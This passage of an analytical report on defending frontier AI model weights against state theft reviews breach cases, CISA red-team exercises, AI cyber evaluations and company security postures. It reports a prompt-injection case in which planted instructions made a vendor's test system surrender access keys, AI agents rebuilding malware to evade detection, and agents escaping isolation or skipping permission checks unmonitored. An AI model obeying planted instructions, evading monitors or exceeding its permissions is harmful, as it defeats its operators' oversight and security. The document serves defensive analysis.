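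Outside help makes it hard to tell how much of Ukraine's success comes from its own defences. A team from US Cyber Command searched Ukrainian networks for intruders in the months before the invasion. Microsoft, ESET and other companies shared what they saw and supplied tools, and a change in Ukrainian law allowed the government to move data to foreign cloud services, out of reach of missiles. Years of earlier attacks had also given the defenders practice against Russia. A small defender can evidently hold off some attacks by a much larger service, but Ukraine had backers whose combined resources exceeded Russia's. An AI company in a small country may have no such backers, particularly if the intruder it fears is an American service.

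### Stuxnet and the limits of isolation

Iran kept the control systems of its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz off the internet. The Stuxnet malware reached them anyway, most likely on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop. It used four zero-days in Windows and changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Versions of the malware circulated for several years before a security company in Belarus identified it in 2010.

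Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that Stuxnet shows how hard such an attack is. The attackers needed intelligence about the centrifuges, rare engineering skills and extensive testing, a combination that only rich states can put together. Secrecy also limited the damage they could do, which had to be small enough to look accidental because obvious sabotage would have led Iran to find the software. Lindsay concludes that attacks of this kind favour strong states over weak ones, but that their complexity makes defence more feasible than people often assume.

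The first half of that conclusion is bad news for a small defender, and the second half applies only partly to AI. The need for secrecy also limits someone sabotaging a training run, but not a thief, who has everything they wanted once the file is out, even if the company discovers the theft the next morning.

But an air gap, a physical separation from other networks, protects better against theft than it did against the sabotage at Natanz. Stuxnet was a small program that only had to get in. A thief has to get terabytes out, and malicious software on an isolated network can't do that by itself. Somebody has to carry out a drive, or the thief has to find a link that the designers left open. Natanz shows that a state can get code across an air gap, but it is much weaker evidence that a state can get a large file back out.

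### A defender facing a possible Western attack

Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese and Russian attackers, partly because American companies and agencies publish so much of it. But the Russian security company Kaspersky has also reported being a victim. In June 2023 it disclosed that someone had infected the iPhones of several dozen of its employees, including managers, in a campaign it named Operation Triangulation. The attack began with an iMessage that the victim did not have to open. It exploited four zero-days, and one step used a hardware feature that Apple had never documented. The attackers could then record sound, track the phone's location and copy stored passwords.

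The earliest traces dated from 2019, so the campaign had run for up to four years. On the day of the disclosure, Russia's security service accused American intelligence of the attack and Apple of helping. Apple denied helping, and Kaspersky didn't name a culprit. Nobody has publicly proved who was responsible, but the quality of the tools suggests that a very capable state was behind the attack.

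Kaspersky's staff found the infection by monitoring traffic on their office Wi-Fi network, outside the phones themselves. The earlier section recommends this approach for devices that can't run monitoring software, and here it detected one of the most sophisticated phone attacks that researchers have described. But detection took years, and Kaspersky failed to prevent the theft or limit it in time.

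Discovery did set the attacker back. Apple patched the flaws, and Kaspersky's published analysis helped other people check their own phones. One broker recently offered up to $7 million for iPhone exploits. At that price, four years of access would have cost $1.75 million a year, a small sum for a large intelligence service if the recordings were useful. Losing four zero-days at once probably hurt the attacker more than the expense.

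### CISA's exercises

In real intrusions, the attacker is unknown and the record is incomplete. Exercises avoid both problems because the attackers write down what they did. CISA has published reports on three especially useful exercises by its red teams. In each, the team first tried to break in and stay hidden. In two, it then gradually made itself easier to detect, to find out what the defenders would notice. CISA describes no zero-days in any of the three, so a state intruder could have used better tools.

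| | Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Federal agency, 2023 | Infrastructure operator, published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months | Eight months, the first five in secret | About three months |
| Way in | Phishing emails | An unpatched web server, then phishing | A backdoor left over from an earlier security test |
| Deepest general access | Control of the main login system | Control of the main login system, and a way into a partner agency | Control of the main login system in about two weeks |
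| Detection | Never during the secret phase | Not until CISA told the security team | After CISA reported the way in |
| Most sensitive targets | Reached neither of two | Reached several | Reached some business systems but not the industrial control devices |

CISA describes the first organisation's cyber posture as mature. The team found no easy way in through any of its more than three million internet addresses and couldn't crack any of 610 service account passwords. So it wrote to seven employees, built rapport with some of them and invited them to a virtual meeting. Two clicked the invitation, and the team then took over the login system and moved between sites undetected.

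It then carried out 13 actions that should have set off a response, such as sending out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data and creating a new top-level administrator. Ten drew no reaction, a poor result for an organisation that regularly tested its own defences. In the other three cases, antivirus software removed one malicious file, defenders isolated one machine, and four users reported a simulated ransomware attack.

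Even so, the team never reached either of the two systems it was after. Those systems were on separate networks, and their administrators used workstations with their own firewalls. A request for a second proof of identity blocked the team at one system, and the team ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other. CISA believed the plan was viable, so the defences had delayed the team and might not have held for another month. But a large organisation whose general network was completely compromised still kept the team out of its most important systems for three months.

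The federal agency had no such inner defences. CISA found that the most sensitive servers the team reached had no noticeable extra protection, so the team could get into them once it controlled the login system. It had gained that control using a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive, including two that nobody had changed for more than eight years.

One internal boundary slowed the team down but didn't stop it. The team fully took over a group of servers running Solaris, an older operating system, but couldn't cross into the Windows network because it had no valid passwords there. It had to start again with phishing. CISA thinks a patient attacker could eventually have guessed a password.

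The agency had bought several layers of defence but was getting the benefit of only some of them, and it missed many clues. Its monitoring didn't flag 8 gigabytes of traffic that a faulty team tool sent out in one afternoon. At that rate, a thief could take 0.2 terabytes, the amount RAND's tenfold discount suggests for a two-terabyte model, in 25 afternoons. Monitoring products caught several of the team's tools, but staff didn't always read the alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on the network without the security team knowing.

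CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes the third exercise, the only one where the defenders fought back. The attacking team sent phishing emails to 13 people, one of whom ran the malicious files. The organisation used two security products on its workstations. The team had learned about only one of them from public sources, and the other blocked the files. Using products from different makers worked here, as did keeping one of them out of public view.

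The team then found a backdoor that an earlier outside tester had left on a web server. CISA reported it to the organisation at once, because real attackers could have used it too. After the warning, the defenders began hunting for intruders. Over several weeks they cut off much of the team's access, leaving it with hidden software on only four machines, and forced it to spend a lot of time rebuilding its position. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would only watch, to let the exercise continue, so nobody knows whether they would have removed the team from the last four machines.

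This is the best public evidence that active defenders can wear down an intruder who already has deep access. It also supports the earlier point that a partial clean-up isn't enough. The team hid in a different way on each of four Linux servers, and it stayed undetected throughout on old machines that couldn't be monitored. The defenders also found the team on an important management server, after noticing a powerful key in use at odd times. In a real attack they would have had to switch that server off, which would have stopped hundreds of systems.

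A limit on the size of each transfer is easy to get round, as a smaller test in the same exercise showed. When the team tried to send out a gigabyte of data at once, a filter probably blocked it. The team then split the data into 100-megabyte pieces, which got through. Hours later the defenders blocked the address and removed the team from the machine, but the data had already gone.

In all three exercises, the ordinary defences around the general network failed. Systems with strong separation and a second login check withstood attack for the length of the exercise, while sensitive systems without extra protection were breached. These results are consistent with the case for concentrating protection on a few assets. They also suggest that the company should assume its office network will be compromised and design the protection of its weights accordingly.

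Three cases are very few. Even if CISA had picked organisations at random, three failures out of three would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as 37%, using the usual 95% standard. The selection wasn't random, because the two infrastructure operators asked for the test and CISA chose to publish exercises that had lessons for others. The exercises had no comparison group, so nobody can say how the first organisation would have done without its separate networks. The time limits favoured the defenders, because a state could continue beyond three months.

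### Missing cases and stolen weights

Public cases are a biased sample because failed intrusions rarely make the news. A company that blocks an attack has little reason to announce it and may want to hide what it knows from the attacker. Successful intrusions that nobody detects are also missing from the sample.

Suppose states make 1,000 serious attempts against strong defenders, and 100 succeed. If defenders discover half of the successes and publish half of those, the public hears of 25. If they publish 1% of the 900 failures, the public hears of nine. Attackers would then appear to succeed 74% of the time, when the real figure was 10%. Under different assumptions, the public record could understate their success rate instead, so a list of famous breaches is not a reliable basis for estimating how often strong defences fail.

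The cases are more reliable as evidence of what causes breaches. However many attacks Microsoft has stopped, intruders used one old key to open mailboxes around the world. Separate investigations by people with different interests also repeatedly found old credentials, unread alerts and unmonitored devices. Zero-days mattered in some cases, but several of the largest losses didn't require any.

The record is even thinner for AI companies, with few publicly known thefts of model weights. The best-known losses were leaks by people who had permission to have the files. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 someone posted a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither company had to detect the leak itself, because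 the files were posted publicly.

A state that stole weights would keep them to itself. The company it stole them from might never find out, as the CIA feared in its own case, and if it did, it might keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the 2023 theft from its staff forum. A thief can run a stolen model on its own machines, where the owner can't see it being used.

Not having heard of the theft of a leading AI model is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a state has already stolen one, and an 80% chance that such a theft would have stayed secret. Hearing of no theft should lower the first figure only to 44%, or to 49% if 95% of such thefts would stay secret. An AI company will learn more about how well its weights are protected by paying a skilled team to try to steal them.

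## Allowing for AI on both sides

Only well-funded organisations could once hire a skilled team to test their defences by attacking them. AI models can now do part of that team's work, for real attackers as well as for defenders. If AI mainly multiplies the efforts of whoever has the most money, a large service will pull further ahead. If it mainly replaces scarce experts, small attackers could do what only states could do before, and a small defender might catch up too. There is some evidence for both effects, and which one dominates depends a good deal on whether anyone is watching the network and how quickly the defender fixes its flaws.

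### Attacks on undefended networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. On its range "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

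Neither range has active defenders or security software, and a model loses nothing by setting off an alert. Detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker a 97% chance overall. But if defenders notice half of the failed attempts and permanently shut the attacker out when they do, its overall chance never exceeds 46%, however many attempts it makes. With a 60% chance per attempt, the limit is 75%.

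AISI planned to add active defences to its ranges, but its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 included no results from a defended range.

### Tests with defenders present

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran AI attackers against AI defenders that could harden machines, look for intruders and respond to them. With the best arrangement of defenders, the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to zero on networks of six and 30 machines. In a military-style exercise, the attacker took all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when an AI defender did. On a simulated business network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three, and the attacker took 45% fewer machines.

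A smaller defending model that a company could run on its own computers did as well as the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, in the military exercise, where the machines already had some hardening. On the business network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the leading model did, but it failed to change passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The hardening in the military exercise apparently made up for the smaller model's poor judgement.

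These results are promising, but most of the researchers work for two companies that sell AI security tools and cyber ranges. The tests on the networks of six and 30 machines also lasted only an hour each, while a state intruder can wait for months. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of its trials of leading models in cyber defence, notes more generally that a model with a high benchmark score may not do as well on real systems.

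### Attacks on real software

Irregular tests AI models on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a browser's JavaScript engine and a mobile device. The browser exploit worked only because the testers had switched off the sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it.

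Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets". Astra's success rate at evading detection was 52%, almost the same as its predecessor's 51%. If other tests confirm that models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, detection will become a more valuable part of a small company's defence.

OpenAI's own assessment sounds more alarming. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts the model at OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can develop zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The two assessments may be compatible, because "hardened" can mean anything from an up-to-date browser to a machine with almost no software on it, and OpenAI relied on its own tests against browsers and operating systems.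 A company should probably assume that ordinary, well-maintained software no longer keeps out the best models, and that the most heavily hardened systems still have an advantage, which could shrink with the next model.

### AI in real operations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The company estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The AI sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check its results.

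By September 2026, Anthropic had seen this way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, and concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals. Its most striking example is a Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, that included two undergraduates. The group's AI agents took apart the software of network appliances, looked for flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Google counted 14 zero-days that attackers exploited in edge devices in all of 2025. Many of the group's finds may have been useless, but a small team could not have searched that fast by hand.

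A Russian group, apparently the same Midnight Blizzard that broke into Microsoft, used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. This weakens the defender's advantage in the kill chain, where an intruder that reuses its tools becomes easier to recognise. But a thief with rebuilt malware must still reach the weights and send out terabytes, so limits on outgoing data and alarms for unusual access should remain more effective than lists of known malicious files.

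In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test system, which then handed over the vendor's access keys. The criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never succeeded. Anthropic reported that the criminal stole keys from customers but never got into Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and it chose to publish the most notable cases. The Changsha group targeted about 50 organisations, but its operators worked hands-on only against victims inside China. Mandiant's recent experience is also more reassuring. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Much stronger models came out in 2026, so his judgement may already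 be dated.

### Which advantages AI copies

If AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to $1,000, a crime syndicate with $1 million can make 1,000 attempts instead of 100, and a state operation with $10 million can make 10,000 instead of 1,000. The syndicate's chance of getting through the seven independent layers in the earlier example rises from 2% to 20%, and the state's rises from 20% to 89%. The syndicate now has the chance that the state had before, but the state's lead has grown from 18 to 69 percentage points.

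A large service can pay for longer attempts as well as more of them. AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and expects that they would do better with more, especially the newest models.

| Advantage of a large service | Small attackers with AI | Small defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Can replace many of them | Can too, but people still have to act on the findings |
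| Zero-days | Can find some of their own | Can find and fix some of the same flaws |
| Tools that nobody has seen before | Can rebuild tools cheaply | Have to look for suspicious behaviour instead |
| Computing power | Often have to buy or steal it | AI companies have plenty, most others don't |
| Telecoms taps, recruited agents, pressure on suppliers | Gain very little | Gain very little |

AI therefore probably narrows the gap between criminals and ordinary state operations more than the gap between ordinary state operations and a state's best ones. A company that built its defences against crime syndicates should now expect those syndicates to attack more like states.

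Small attackers also get the technology soon after the leading companies do. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. Defenders with early access to a new model therefore have a few months to fix the vulnerabilities it can find before almost anyone can use a similar model.

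### Finding flaws and installing fixes

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, tries to use that time. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and offered up to $100 million in free use. At the launch, Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99% of them still unpatched. Maintainers had had little time to fix them, so the figure mostly reflects how much faster AI can find flaws than people can repair them.

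In the best-known success so far, a single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser that April fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla controls the browser's code, and most users' copies update automatically. Many organisations lack these advantages.

AI can also write the patches. In the final of an American government contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A company can use AI to look for mistakes in how it has set up its own systems, too. When AISI tried several models on its research platform, each found something worth fixing. The models had different strengths, so it makes sense to use more than one.

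Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the owner of the vulnerable machine installs the fix. If a defender finds 90 of a system's 100 flaws and installs fixes for all of them, ten remain. If it installs only half the fixes, 55 remain, and attackers can learn about 45 of those by reading the published patches. AI makes it easier to turn a patch into an exploit. In one benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, each with its patch, and asked it to build exploits. Astra got full marks, although OpenAI suspects it had memorized some of the flaws in training.

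Fast patching can still help even if attackers exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch exists, as Mandiant estimates. If attackers exploited a quarter of the flaws 58 days before the patch and the rest ten days after it, the average would still be seven days before. A company that patched within a week would fix three-quarters of the flaws before attackers exploited them. But patching doesn't help against other ways in. Kutscher reports that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an exploit, while others began with, for example, a phone call that tricked an employee.

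Small systems benefit most from all this, partly because their owners can patch every machine. If each machine has a 99% chance of getting a patch in time, the chance that all of them do is 90% for ten machines and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 machines.

A system also gets safer with each search only if the search removes flaws faster than programmers add them. Suppose a system has 50 flaws and each AI search finds half of those that remain. After six rounds of searching and fixing, less than one flaw is left on average. If programmers add ten new flaws before every search, the number left after each search levels off at about ten. A fixed program that runs a finished model is closer to the first case, and the constantly changing code of a training cluster is closer to the second. Both calculations assume that each search is as good as the last, but an AI that keeps missing the same kind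 of flaw will stop making progress.

AI should also make it cheaper to rewrite old code in languages that prevent memory-safety flaws, though people still have to check that the new version works. At 500 lines a day, one engineer could review a 20,000-line program in 40 days, but ten million lines would take about 80 working years. A company can therefore rewrite the small program that guards its weights long before it can rewrite all the software on its office network.

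AI could therefore help a small defender come much closer to finding nearly every flaw, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model requires. But the defender needs access to AI models about as good as the attacker's, since Astra found zero-days that its predecessor missed. An American AI company may have the best model before anyone else. A firm in Seoul or Paris may have to ask a foreign company for access or wait for an open model.

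### Investigating alerts and responding

AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also recommends using AI to investigate threats and automate the response. Small teams would probably benefit most. If a team can examine only 50 of its 500 daily alerts and picks them at random, it misses nine out of ten real attacks. An AI system that read all 500 and dismissed 95% of the false ones would leave the team about 25 false alarms to examine. Even if the system also dismissed one real alert in ten, the team would catch 90% of the real ones instead of 10%.

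Speed matters as much as volume. Anthropic reports that one criminal went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In the race model, defenders who take a median of one day to find and remove an intruder would stop about 8% of thefts that take three hours. If AI cut the median to 30 minutes, they would stop about 98%.

But an AI defender can also cause damage. *ARENA* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether automated defences work on unfamiliar networks, lists several typical mistakes. A language model may invent network addresses, act on machines outside its remit, or isolate a working server before anyone has collected evidence from it. An attacker could also plant instructions in a log file the model reads, much as the Russian-speaking criminal did with the AI vendor's test system. The defending agent should therefore have as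 little access as possible.

Defenders can sensibly let the AI take steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing an outgoing transfer or freezing one account, and require a person to approve the rest. This is easier on a small, hardened system, where there are few legitimate transfers and a mistaken pause does little harm. On a sprawling network, the same agent could shut down hundreds of services before anyone stopped it.

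In 2026, AI agents left several test environments that were meant to be isolated. A company should therefore check isolation while a system is running, for example by regularly trying to send harmless data out from inside and treating any success as an emergency.

### When layers share the same encryption

On 2 December 2026, the NSA told American agencies that run national security systems to speed up their move to stronger encryption. AI companies had privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA did not name the affected methods. A US official said the warning was not about a theoretical finding Anthropic had published earlier that week.

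In a joint statement quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA and two other government bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. The NSA wants agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard even for future quantum computers. It advises them to isolate and monitor any system they can't upgrade immediately.

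The danger for a company that relies on layers is a common-mode failure, in which one flaw defeats several layers at once. Its remote-access gateway, login tokens, software updates and the attestation that releases the weights' decryption key may all depend on the same kind of digital signature. An attacker who could forge that signature would defeat all four. In the earlier example of seven layers, that would raise an attempt's chance of success from about one in 4,600 to about one in 37. Buying the four layers from separate suppliers wouldn't help if all four products used the same mathematics.

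A company can reduce this risk in a few ways:

- List the encryption and signature methods that each layer uses, including those inside bought products, and look for any that several layers share.
- Combine an older method with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. Replacing one with the other would only move the risk, especially as Anthropic's published finding concerned a possible quantum attack on post-quantum encryption.
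- Use a different family of signatures for the most important job, such as approving the software that can read the weights.
- Keep some layers that don't depend on encryption at all. Guards, one-way links and hardware egress limits work the same whether or not someone has broken a cipher.

Small systems have an advantage here too. HeadTopics' *NSA Warning* reports that large organisations with complex, custom-built systems face a much more disruptive overhaul than smaller ones that can rely on their software suppliers. An AI company could upgrade the handful of machines that hold its weights first, and isolate them further until the upgrade is finished.

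The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. Weights stolen this way would probably be long out of date by then, but staff records could still help a foreign service recruit an insider, and some training methods might remain useful. The company should move the staff records and training methods to stronger encryption early.

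## Judging the cost, the present state and the need for government help

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security reviews had put both companies at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but not leading state services.

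### Where the leading companies stand

Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, gave a slightly harsher assessment on the record. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. These judgements may rest on some of the same information, so they shouldn't count as three independent ratings.

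Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the company also objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Neither Gupta nor Daily Sabah mentions this objection, so it remains unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the ratings are less certain. They could be too harsh or too lenient, because a reviewer outside the company can't see its best defences or weaknesses such as an old test account without a second login check.

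Anthropic's own publications make a rating near SL3 believable. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) describes a security programme that protects weights against most attackers who don't work for a state. The programme doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic wrote that defending against state intruders and sophisticated insiders would take more investment than it had made so far.

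The August report excludes the same kinds of attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. It adds that no leading AI developer can yet stop them. Both reports list the same ten controls, among them egress limits, a second person's approval for access to the weights, and a ban on unapproved software. The August version hides caveats on six of them without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether security improved much between the two reports.

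Anthropic's treatment of insiders is the clearest sign that it falls short of a full SL3. The February report defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it covers ordinary engineers. Linwei Ding, who copied Google's files with a notes app, would have counted as sophisticated if his job had given him such access.

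Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025. It reasoned that the security level existed mainly to stop large numbers of people from using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft. By that reasoning, a few employees who could steal the weights barely changed the risk. That is a fair argument about weapons, but a foreign intelligence service needs only one person to steal the weights for it.

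Two incidents in the August report also suggest that coverage is patchy. In April 2026 contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an access key and used the unreleased Mythos Preview model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. In the other incident, an employee's AI agent started further agents that skipped permission checks on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of these agents. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which a careful thief would avoid doing.

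The gap may also grow. Anthropic expects to have more to defend as it adds computing power from suppliers whose security varies, and it expects attackers to improve faster than defenders. It points out that blocking other ways to copy a model makes theft more attractive. In the earlier example, distillation reduced the extra value of stealing a $200 million model to $120 million. If the company blocked distillation completely, theft would be worth the full $200 million.

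OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose less information that outsiders can use for comparison. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses its own High and Critical levels, which don't translate directly into RAND's. In 2025 the company reportedly tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff, partly in response to DeepSeek (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025)). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's levels as targets for models with particular abilities, such as SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. These targets don't show how well the company protects its current models.

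### What stronger security costs in speed

Rosen said companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten supply-chain controls and give fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. For a company that already spends billions on chips, lost research time is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of guards and shielding.

Suppose a company is four months ahead of its closest rival, and a theft would let that rival catch up. If tighter security slows research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Counting only the effect on its lead, the security is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 30 percentage points, because a 30% chance of losing a four-month lead is an average loss of 1.2 months.

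| Slowdown in research | Progress lost each year | Reduction in the yearly chance of theft that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 6 percentage points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 30 percentage points |
| 25% | 3 months | 75 percentage points |

A company can therefore believe that a state may well steal its model and still rationally decide against isolating its researchers. But this calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. It also assumes that the company would lose only its lead, when stolen training methods could help a rival for several generations of models. Both omissions make the company's break-even point too high for society.

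Some security measures disrupt work much more than others. Requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights occasionally delays a few engineers, while moving all research to a network with no internet connection affects everyone every day. If an engineer runs ten small experiments a day and isolation adds 15 minutes to each, the company loses two and a half hours of that engineer's time daily. Better tools inside the isolated network could remove much of the delay, so a company that builds them early will lose less time later.

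No leading AI company has published a measured figure for this slowdown, though Anthropic has been trying to find one.

### Anthropic's trial of an isolated research environment

Anthropic publishes its security plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with target dates and logs changes. In April 2026 it chose two ambitious security projects: a mock research environment with extreme security, and a way to prove which model had produced an answer.

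On 5 May Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By 19 October Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and studied the systems that would take longest to adapt to running without an outside connection. Most of the effort went into running real workloads in prototype environments to see how much productivity it would lose. It also listed the controls it would need and began using them. It plans to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future".

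The prototype left out matching physical security because Anthropic prioritised other work. That is a large omission if the intruder is a state, especially since shielding is slow to add to a finished building. Testing software on an isolated network can measure how much it slows researchers down, but leaves untested whether the finished system would resist someone who bribed a technician. In October Anthropic added separate goals for data centre security and for the security of the machines it runs directly.

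Starting with finished models makes sense, because inference is easier to isolate than training. But the weights would still be exposed while researchers trained the model, and Anthropic gave no date for isolating training. So the doubts it expressed in May could still apply to research, even though it has found an approach for inference.

The other project produced a system that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. To build it, Anthropic began digitally signing all the text its models send around internally, which has already exposed one harmless fault. The system mainly protects integrity and won't stop a thief who has found another way to copy the weights.

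The security improvements may also come later than the models they need to protect. Anthropic aims to finish "a strong majority" of its list of general security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its models could automate the work of large research teams, which would make them far more valuable to steal. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. If the models arrive that early and the security work finishes on its deadline, the models could exist for several months before the work is done.

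### Why SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry

Earlier versions of Anthropic's main safety policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that approach and separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

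Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry, but does not include it in its own plans. It thinks developers will probably need this level of security when models can help moderately resourced teams with expert backing create new chemical or biological weapons, or can greatly accelerate the work of leading research teams. Its working test for the second condition is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic's own plans for that stage include ambitious security research and near-complete monitoring of its AI development.

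The company describes this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development. To see why the problem is real, suppose three companies have equally good models and a state has a 30% chance of stealing each one.

| Who improves security | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
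|---|---|
| Nobody | 66% |
| One company, cutting its own risk to 5% | 53% |
| All three, each cutting its risk to 5% | 14% |

If one company acts alone, only its research slows, and the state's overall chance falls by just 13 percentage points. If all three act, that chance falls by 52 points and none of them falls behind the others. This is a good argument for a rule that binds every leading developer, but a weaker one for waiting until such a rule exists, since the first company's improvement still helps.

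The argument also fails when one company is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get an equal model elsewhere. The policy partly allows for this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development or release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to match its competitors' protection if all of those with such models have strong protection. Both promises depend on what Anthropic can learn about rivals' secret work, and it admits it will often lack this information.

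Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the new policy among his reasons for doubting the company, because it drops unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered his wider criticism with a list of decisions that had hurt the company, including the delay in releasing Mythos and its support for export controls (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). These are reasonable evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts a commercial loss for safety, but they don't replace a commitment that outsiders could have held it to when security became expensive.

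SL4 may also be too low for the purpose Anthropic gives it. Anthropic wants developers of models that can automate research to show that even teams backed by the strongest states won't become much more dangerous by stealing the weights. RAND designed SL4 for those states' standard operations and SL5 for their top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would surely be a top priority.

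### What only governments can add

In its 2024 report, RAND expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, puts more of the responsibility on the companies. According to Gupta, she told the Financial Times that they could do far more and should "frankly be required to". The two positions are compatible, because companies can fix old accounts and delete spare copies today but can't buy certain other kinds of protection.

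**Threat intelligence.** Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified assessments. An intelligence service may know that a foreign team is studying a particular company or has broken into one of its suppliers. In the earlier race model, a theft that took 60 days had a 71% chance of success when defenders found half of all intruders within 122 days. If a government had a 30% chance of warning the company before the theft finished, the chance of success would fall to 50%. But an agency may hold back a warning to protect its source, and the company needs staff who are cleared to read it and senior enough to act on it.

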